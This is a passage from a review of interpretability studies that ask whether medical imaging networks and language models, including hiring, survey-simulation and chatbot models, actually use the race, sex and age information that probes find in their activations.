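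The researchers then used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together. With the small neural networks, the AUROC for identifying members stayed at about 0.70 for one X-ray network, BiomedCLIP, and 0.91 for RAD-DINO. But the classifiers became fairer to younger patients. The table shows how much more often they called ill patients under 40 healthy than ill patients aged 60 to 80:

| Network | Gap before (percentage points) | Gap after | AUROC for age before | AUROC for age after |
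|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 16.7 | 5.4 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| RAD-DINO | 13.6 | 10.1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The last two columns are from a small neural-network probe. The gap narrowed more in the network that lost more information about age, as one would expect if the classifiers used age. But two networks are too few to establish this pattern, and the researchers did not erase age on its own or compare the effect with a shuffled baseline. With BiomedCLIP, the classifiers had missed illnesses slightly less often in patients aged 80 and over than in those aged 60 to 80, but after erasure they missed them slightly more often in the older group.

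The results for race were weaker. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 10.6 to 9.6.

### Why the studies disagree

Yang and colleagues found that networks that encoded patient characteristics more strongly had larger fairness gaps, while Brown and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and Sharma all found that encoding did not reliably indicate use. The studies made different comparisons, however, and Yang and colleagues compared networks trained for the same task on the same data. Brown and colleagues also found a correlation among such networks, but it did not hold across networks trained on different data. Kim and colleagues compared different characteristics, and Sharma compared different foundation models. How useful a characteristic is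 for predicting a disease depends on the data, so a probe score from one dataset is weak evidence of use in another.

The disagreement about race comes partly from how use was measured. Kim and colleagues recorded the loss in AUROC, which can stay almost the same even when a model treats one group much worse. Suppose two groups are equally large and half of each is sick. Healthy patients' scores average 0 and sick patients' scores average 2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model flags everyone above 1. It misses 16% of sick patients in each group. If the model instead uses race to subtract 0.5 from every score in one group, it misses 31% of that group's sick patients, but the overall AUROC only falls from 0.921 to 0.915. Erasing race would raise the AUROC back to 0.921, so a test based on lost AUROC would not detect that the model uses race.

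Real models show a similar contrast between AUROC and error rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers at two hospitals. No classifier's AUROC differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital, but the false alarm rate did for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The tests would usually have missed AUROC differences below about 0.07 or 0.08.

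The same pattern appeared with classifiers built on a network with random weights. A gap in error rates is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to recognise race. For instance, a gap can arise if the disease is more severe in one group and members of that group tend to have higher scores as a result. This weakens the evidence for racial shortcuts from Yang and colleagues' correlations more than the evidence from Brown and colleagues' experiment, in which the gap changed when they changed the encoding.

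The comparison also suggests that much of the performance gap Kim and colleagues found between racial groups in MIMIC-CXR may be noise. The AUROC differed between groups by 0.069 on average, and erasing race lowered the AUROC by far less. But Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.046 in their own test at the same hospital.

The word "shortcut" also has different meanings. For Sharma, a classifier takes a shortcut if age helps only because it predicts the disease in that dataset. Brown and colleagues reserve the term for effects that change fairness without considerably improving performance. The use of age behind the 0.09 loss in AUROC on PAPILA is a shortcut by Sharma's definition, but it might count as legitimate by Brown's. Doctors also consider age when they estimate the risk of glaucoma. In practice, it matters whether the link between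 age and disease in the training data will hold for the patients the model will assess. The link in PAPILA probably will not hold, because the healthy patients in that dataset were unusually young.

The researchers also differed in how much of the model they trained. Glocker, Brown and Yang and their colleagues trained whole networks on disease, so the networks could learn to encode age or race more strongly if that helped detect disease. Kim and colleagues, Askari and Golnari, and Sharma (in the matched tests) mainly trained new classifiers on frozen general-purpose networks. All the experiments that changed the encoding also involved training a new network or classifier, which could compensate for the missing information. None of the researchers edited the encoding of race in an already trained disease detector and checked whether the same patient's diagnosis changed.

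## Do language models use the personal characteristics they encode?

Karvonen and Marks ran an experiment on language models that screen job applicants that is still missing for disease detectors. They edited the encoding of race and sex in trained models and checked whether decisions about the same résumés changed. The edit almost closed gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. A study of simulated survey answers seems to show the opposite, because its model encoded demographic groups in detail but hardly used that information.

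### Editing race and sex in a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks gave a model several versions of each of about 110 real résumés, changing only the name and pronouns, and asked it whether to interview the applicant. Any gap in interview rates between versions was therefore caused by the name or pronouns. Each prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

With little context, four openly available models had average racial gaps of 2 points or less. The gaps grew when the researchers added the job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers website. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had also shown little racial bias before, but with these additions they had gaps of 7 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. They remained about as large when the researchers deleted the passages on diversity from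 Meta's text.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet decided differently on 63 résumés depending on the name, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

The researchers found the directions for race and sex in short synthetic texts about decisions such as hiring and lending, not in the résumés. They then edited the activations h at every layer and every token:

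h′ = h − Σ (u·h − b)u

The sum is over the two directions u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit moves every applicant to that midpoint. A cruder edit, which set the position to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The table shows the percentage of applicants that each model chose to interview with Meta's text in the prompt, averaged over the four instructions:

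| Model | White, before edit | Black, before edit | White, after edit | Black, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 |

After the edit, no average gap by race or sex exceeded 2.4 points in any test. But averaging can hide gaps in opposite directions. With one instruction, the edited Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2 points.

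### What the edit removed

Changing the name changed the decisions, and neutralising the two directions removed almost all of this effect, so the effect probably passes through those directions. Mistral's results fit this explanation well, because the rate for Black applicants fell to the rate for White applicants, as if the edit had removed an advantage.

The result for Gemma 3 12B is less clear. After the edit, it selected 67% of both groups for interview, more than the 59% it had selected from the favoured group before. Removing a racial preference should not raise the interview rate for both groups, so the edit must have changed something else as well, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell by 3.7 points, compared with at most 1.1 points for the other three models.

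The directions might also encode traits that correlate with race. Names can suggest age, class or region, and the average difference between two sets of names includes all of these. The test with college affiliations provides some evidence against an explanation based on names alone. Those résumés contained no names, but Mistral favoured applicants from historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. The edit used directions that the researchers had found without using colleges, yet it changed this to a gap of 1 point in the other direction.

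The models may still have used a correlate of race that names and colleges share. For example, a model might associate both with diversity programmes. Making equally large edits along random directions, or along a direction for something like region, would show whether the result is specific to race, but Karvonen and Marks report no such control. They also did not test whether moving applicants towards the opposite group reversed the preference. Their results are good evidence that the models used race or a close correlate, but do not show which.

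### Résumés without names

Tan and colleagues asked models to guess applicants' ethnicity and gender from Singapore résumés that contained no names, only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models scored 0.93 to nearly 1 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender, where 1 is perfect. People did about equally well.

The researchers then tested hiring decisions by 18 models. In one test, a model compared each résumé with an otherwise identical one that lacked the personal details. In the other, it scored résumés separately, and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. The gap between the highest and lowest of the eight groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. Chinese men ranked highest on average in both tests. Indian applicants ranked lowest in the comparisons and Malay women in the scoring. Asking the models for a short explanation slightly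 increased the average gap.

Tests that vary details in a résumé, such as languages or clubs, measure unequal treatment directly, which no probe can do. They also work on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot access. But they don't show how the details affect the decision. A model that can guess ethnicity when asked does not necessarily do so while scoring a résumé. It might prefer Mandarin because the language is useful for business, or a robotics club because it suggests technical skill. When only the stated languages differed, all four models tested chose the version listing Mandarin most often, although none of the job descriptions required a particular language.

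The harm to an applicant may be the same under either explanation, but the difference matters to a developer because editing an ethnicity direction would help only if the model's preference depends on that direction. Applying Karvonen and Marks's edit to these résumés could distinguish the two explanations.

### Survey answers from a simulated person

Researchers also use language models to predict how different groups of people would answer opinion surveys. Robbani tested whether Mistral-7B uses what it encodes about 169 such groups, each defined by two characteristics. The standard for comparison was real answers from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's US survey panel.

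The representational similarity analysis covered 1,089 locations, including every attention head. The correlation between distances in the model and distances in the surveys reached 0.63 after correction for choosing the best location. The words in the group names explain only part of this correlation. In one attention head, it was still 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six kinds of group after Robbani controlled for how similar the words were.

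Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt with one from another group barely brought the model's answers closer to that group's real answers. Robbani measured the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers must move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The swap reduced this distance by only about 0.004, compared with a total error of about 0.37. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but changing the age in the prompt moved the prediction by only 1.7 points.

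Robbani describes this as moving the predictions by under 2% of their error, which may understate how much the model responds to identity. The measure counts only net movement towards the new group's real answers, so strong reactions could cancel out if many were in the wrong direction. Most of the error also has little to do with differences between groups. For groups defined by age and party, the model's error was 0.300, compared with 0.133 from predicting the average answer of the other groups. In the age example, the shift was 15% of the real difference.

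### Copying one group's activations into another's prompt

To find where identity affects the answers, Robbani copied the outputs of all 32 attention heads in a layer from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, at the point where the prompt states the person's identity. Robbani chose layer 11 in advance because it contained the head that best matched the surveys across all types of group.

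| Groups defined by | Correlation with surveys | Shift from swapping the whole identity | p-value for copying layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.0176 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

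The combination of race and ideology showed the clearest effect, although its arrangement in the model matched the surveys poorly. Only this result remained significant after correction for the 12 tests at locations fixed in advance. Robbani concludes that how faithfully a model represents groups does not determine how much it uses those representations.

Six kinds of group, each with only 12 pairs of identities, are too few to establish this as a general rule. The rank correlation between the match with surveys and the strength of the effect at layer 11 is about 0.2, but the true relationship could be much stronger or negative. The contrast between the top and bottom of the table is also weaker than the p-values suggest, because copying layer 11 produced 41% of the full-swap shift for age and party, and 42% for race and ideology.

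Education and income provide a better counterexample. The arrangement matched the surveys well, but copying activations had no clear effect at any layer. Even so, swapping the whole identity had its largest effect on these groups, so the information must reach the answer somehow. Copying one layer at a time would miss this if other layers also held the identity. Robbani acknowledges this possibility but did not test it for education and income.

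The model may also have had less information to use than the correlation of 0.63 suggests. Robbani measured that correlation with prompts that described only the person. When the prompts also included a survey question, the correlation in the main head fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income, and it also fell for four of the other five kinds of group. A probe on the same head could hardly predict which groups would agree most with a particular question. The correlation between its predicted order and the real order was between −0.05 and 0.07, although survey noise would allow a correlation above 0.8. The head reflects which groups tend to have similar opinions overall, but contains little information about their answers to individual questions.

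The similar arrangement of groups also appeared in Qwen3-8B and two models derived from it, but Robbani copied activations only in Mistral-7B. In a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, swapping the identity moved the predictions by 3.9% of their error.

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) reports a similar contrast in Gemma 3 4B. The model wrote 270 introductions to academic articles as either a British or a Chinese academic. A linear probe identified the nationality from the activations with 96.8% accuracy, but the researchers found no significant difference in the language features they measured across the whole texts. The high accuracy is not surprising, because the prompt stated the nationality and the model could draw on it while writing. The texts may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

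### Why the hiring and survey results differ

The hiring study suggests one explanation, that a model may use the same encoding in one context but not in another. With simple prompts, the models Karvonen and Marks tested hardly favoured either race, much as identity hardly affected Mistral-7B's survey answers. The racial gap appeared only when the prompts included details about the company.

Part of that increase may come from stricter selection. Mistral Small selected 87% of applicants for interviews with the simple prompts but only 40% with Meta's text, and a preference can change few outcomes when almost everyone gets an interview. If a name changed the log-odds of an interview equally in both settings, the 12-point gap with Meta's text would correspond to a gap of about 5 points with the simple prompts. The actual gap was 2 points, so stricter selection probably doesn't explain the whole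 increase.

The outcomes also differ in how much a small change affects them. A hiring model has to answer yes or no, so a tiny change can reverse a close decision. For example, if a name adds 0.1 to the log-odds of "yes" and 12% of résumés fall short of the cut-off by 0.1 or less, the interview rate rises by 12 percentage points. On a survey question with two equally likely answers, the same change moves the predicted share choosing one answer only from 50% to 52.5%.

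The two studies also count different things as an effect. Any consistent preference for one group increases the hiring gap, whether or not the preference has a factual basis. In the survey study, identity counts only if it brings the prediction closer to a group's real answers. A model that relied heavily on inaccurate stereotypes could therefore show a large hiring gap but appear to make almost no use of identity in the survey study.

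The interventions are also hard to compare. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every token, so the model could not easily recover the removed information from copies in later layers. Robbani changed one layer at a time, at the tokens that state the identity. The hiring models were also larger than Robbani's main model and, unlike it, were trained to follow instructions. To find out which of these differences matters most, researchers could apply both interventions to one model on both tasks.

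### Whether probe scores predicted bias in earlier models

If a probe score could predict biased behaviour, auditors would need fewer interventions. Studies of older models suggested that it might. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that a small language model stored gender information mainly in its word vectors, and that altering the bias in these vectors also changed the bias in a later task.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested the link between encoded gender and biased predictions more directly. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from biographies, using either the original data or data altered to reduce gender bias. To measure how easily a probe could read gender from the model's representations, they calculated how many times shorter the online code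 for the gender labels was than a code that didn't use the representations. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and how much better the model recognised the occupation for women than for men. They then retrained only the last layer and measured the bias again.

| Training data | Ease of reading gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
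|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples more than halved the bias, but gender remained almost as easy to read, and most of the bias returned when the researchers retrained the last layer. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a high probe score can show that a repair is superficial. In these results, though, a low score did not show that a repair had worked, since removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to read but hardly reduced the bias. The score also reflects how obvious gender is from the biographies, because a version of RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.6, higher than the model trained on the original data.

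Probe scores followed bias more closely in a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Adding gender-swapped copies of the training sentences lowered the probe score, which measures how easily gender can be read from the model, from 2.0 to 1.5. It also reduced the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points.

In other cases, reducing a bias made the relevant feature easier to read. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models often rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. One method of discouraging this shortcut raised accuracy on misleading examples from 39% to 75%. But a measure of how easily word overlap can be read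 from the activations also rose, from 3.2 to 4.8. This may be because a model must detect a misleading feature to avoid being misled by it.

Mendelson and Belinkov found that models that relied less on a shortcut usually encoded it more strongly. Across seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, the correlation between lower reliance and stronger encoding was positive in six, from 0.29 to 0.76, and −0.26 in the seventh. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none is statistically significant on its own. But strengthening one of the methods for reducing reliance step by step also made the shortcuts easier to detect in the models' representations. The study did not cover personal characteristics, so the same might not hold for race or sex.

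Karvonen and Marks also looked for internal signs that could predict bias in hiring. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features with the largest estimated effect on the decision in simple prompts. Models with more race and gender features among these features seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. They had too few models to draw a firm conclusion, and they could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

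### A chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot may also encode guesses about its user. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They used these probes in a dashboard that shows users what the chatbot appears to have inferred about them and lets them change those inferences. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the dashboard helped participants expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control.

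The probes were accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that a classifier did about as well by counting only the single words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the conversations, without using a language model. Chen's team used two kinds of probe. One read the activations after an added prompt that asked about the user. The other, used to change the encoded attribute, read them at the end of the user's message.

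| Attribute | Most common answer (%) | Wording alone (%) | Probe after an added prompt (%) | Probe after the user's message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 50 | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 33 | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 96 | 97 | 95 |

The wording revealed so much because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had generated the conversations by simulating users with a given attribute. Some of the clues came from the writing style of the model simulating the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% for the three attributes tested.

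Garg points out that these results do not rule out an internal representation of the user. The chatbot could have inferred a user's age from the same words the classifier used. Testing this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

To test whether the chatbot uses a user attribute it encodes, researchers could compare the effect of editing that attribute with the effect of equally large random edits. They could also check whether its replies to real users who differ only in that attribute differ in the same way as its replies before and after the edit.
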